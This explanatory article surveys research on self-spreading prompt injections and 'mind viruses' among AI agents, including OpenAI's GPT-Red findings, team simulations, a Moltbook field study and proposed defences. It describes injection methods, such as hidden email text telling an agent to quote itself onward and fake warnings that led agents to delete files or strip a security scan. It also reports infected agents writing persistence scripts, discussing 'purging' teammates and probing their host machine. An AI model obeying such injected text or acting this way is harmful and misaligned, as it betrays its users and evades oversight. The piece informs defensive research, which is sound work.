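Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested teams of six agents working on a shared coding project. A message in favour of AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Benign messages, such as one about protecting whales, spread more widely. When the infected agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent, few agents adopted its message, which fits the results for line and star networks.

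Infected teams sometimes did more than change the subject. In the AI supremacy runs on Gemini 3 Flash, agents wrote scripts to keep the message in place and discussed "purging" teammates who had not adopted it. The most serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent probed the network for information about the machine it was running on.

Resistance varied between models and didn't always rise with ability. In the chain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages even when the researchers had written them into its core file. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on, and agents with an almost empty core file were easier to infect.

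### One paragraph of warning

The simulations of infectious images included no safeguards between agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a very simple one, a paragraph in the core file telling the agent to beware of patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. None of the four action messages spread when this paragraph was included.

They then tried to break the defence by evolving new messages against agents that had the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 messages, none had spread beyond one agent. This test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and they don't rule out that a stronger jailbreak could make a model ignore the warning. But they argue that defenders currently have the advantage, because the only messages they could get to spread contained an open request to be passed on, which makes those messages detectable.

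Some protected agents also persuaded their infected partners to remove the message from their core files. This resembles Cowpox in that the cure spreads through the same conversations as the infection, but here a cured agent doesn't have to keep returning to one picture or subject.

The warning would probably do much less against a virus image. It works because the model recognises the request in a message, and an adversarial image contains no such request. In *Agent Smith*, the retrieval module chooses the image, so the agent doesn't decide to forward it. An attacker who expected the warning could also include it in the sample prompts when optimizing the image. Nobody appears to have tested this.

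Aichberger and colleagues suggest a safeguard that might suit images better. A separate checker would see the user's request and the agent's next action but not the screen, so the image couldn't influence it. It could stop an agent from sharing a post nobody asked it to share. It would be less useful among agents that chat with each other, because sending a picture is normal there, though it could still block an unexpected command.

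### OpenAI's self-copying injections

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models were vulnerable to self-copying prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI had found the self-copying kind in June with GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models.

In the simplest example, a user asked an AI assistant to reply to an email from a personal trainer's assistant. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the email contained hidden text with instructions to answer in Spanish and quote the whole email at the end of the reply. The AI did both, so its reply carried the hidden text to the recipient. Quoting an email is ordinary and copies the text exactly, so this kind of injection avoids the loss that Men and colleagues observed when agents used their own words.

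Other examples did more damage. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a fake system warning that led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another injection led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script. The email and file examples used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. A longer attack through the messaging service Slack worked on GPT-5.5.

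All of this happened in simulated environments, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them. Cross points out that the published examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. They show that a commercial model can produce the next copy, but they don't include a transmission rate, so we can't tell whether such an injection would spread or die out.

OpenAI now includes self-copying among GPT-Red's goals during training, so that future models will already have been exposed to such attacks. OpenAI reports that this kind of training made GPT-5.6 Sol fail one-sixth as often on its hardest test of direct prompt injections. The comparison is with GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, according to The Hacker News (2026). If the same improvement applied to self-copying injections, any that produced fewer than six further copies on the older model would die out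 on the newer one. But the figure comes from text attacks, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to an adversarial image.

### Has anyone seen this outside a simulation?

None of these researchers or companies reports an infectious image spreading among agents in actual use. There is evidence of attempts to spread infectious text, but no evidence that any succeeded.

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for mind viruses on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of participants at its peak. They started with 1.4 million posts published up to 18 March 2026, removed a large spam campaign and searched the rest for language typical of self-spreading messages. That left about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors.

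One message asked agents to post in a particular forum, save the request in their memory and add it to all their future posts. When the researchers plotted who was posting and when, they found that seven accounts, all posting at the same steady rate, had produced most of the traffic that had looked like a successful infection. A few other agents did follow the instruction, but they stopped soon after the seven did, and the message had spread at most one step.

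A second case, a mock religion called Crustafarianism, lasted a little longer after its main promoter slowed down. Humans had also taken an interest in it, so some of the spread may have passed through them rather than directly from agent to agent.

The researchers then built a small copy of Moltbook and tried to evolve messages that would spread there. The method that had worked in private conversations failed. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the message. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding conventional malware, an installation script that overwrote the agent's core file.

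These findings cover one network over a few months. The search also relied on explicit wording, so it would have missed an infection that spread without a written request to share it, as an adversarial image would.

### Why some researchers consider the threat remote

Papadopoulos and colleagues call mind viruses "a real but currently limited threat". Making one takes considerable effort and may fail, and a message that works on one model often fails on another. Attackers also rarely need a mind virus. In a typical coding team the agents share a machine, so compromising one of them is enough. On an open network like Moltbook, an attacker can flood the site with posts instead.

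The same reasoning applies even more strongly to images. The attacker needs a model's weights and a system that passes images around. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that an image will usually fail on any model outside the targeted group. They conclude that multimodal models may resist transferred attacks better than language models or image classifiers do.

### Why others expect it to grow

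Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents that operate computers become as common as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, an attack that succeeds once in a million attempts would still compromise hundreds of systems, and each could spread the attack further. They advise people to avoid such agents for now or run them only on isolated machines without sensitive data. Their arithmetic is correct if a single attack reaches every user, but it doesn't show that the attack would spread by itself. For that, each compromised system would have to compromise more than one other on average.

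OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its user. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the company accepts that it may never eliminate prompt injections completely but is optimistic about reducing the risk.

Attacks that don't spread already work on commercial products. In September 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs disclosed flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that let a poisoned web form hijack agents and steal customer data, according to Cross. Salesforce had fixed the flaws by then. An infectious attack could enter a system the same way.

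Papadopoulos and colleagues also expect the threat to increase, despite their verdict on today's systems. They are concerned about companies in which many specialised agents work together and only a few deal with outsiders. An attacker trying to reach an agent with special permissions might have to go through several others, and a self-spreading message could then be the only way to reach it. The message would also be hard to remove, because if the company reset a few agents at a time, those still infected could reinfect them.

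There is a fairly strong case that the threat from text attacks will grow, because the attacker doesn't need the model's weights and companies are connecting more agents to email, files and each other. The main argument against this is that simple defences have worked so far. For image attacks, growth depends on a large population of agents running the same open model and automatically handling each other's pictures. A popular agent program that came with one open model and a shared picture feed would come close to the conditions in *Agent Smith*.
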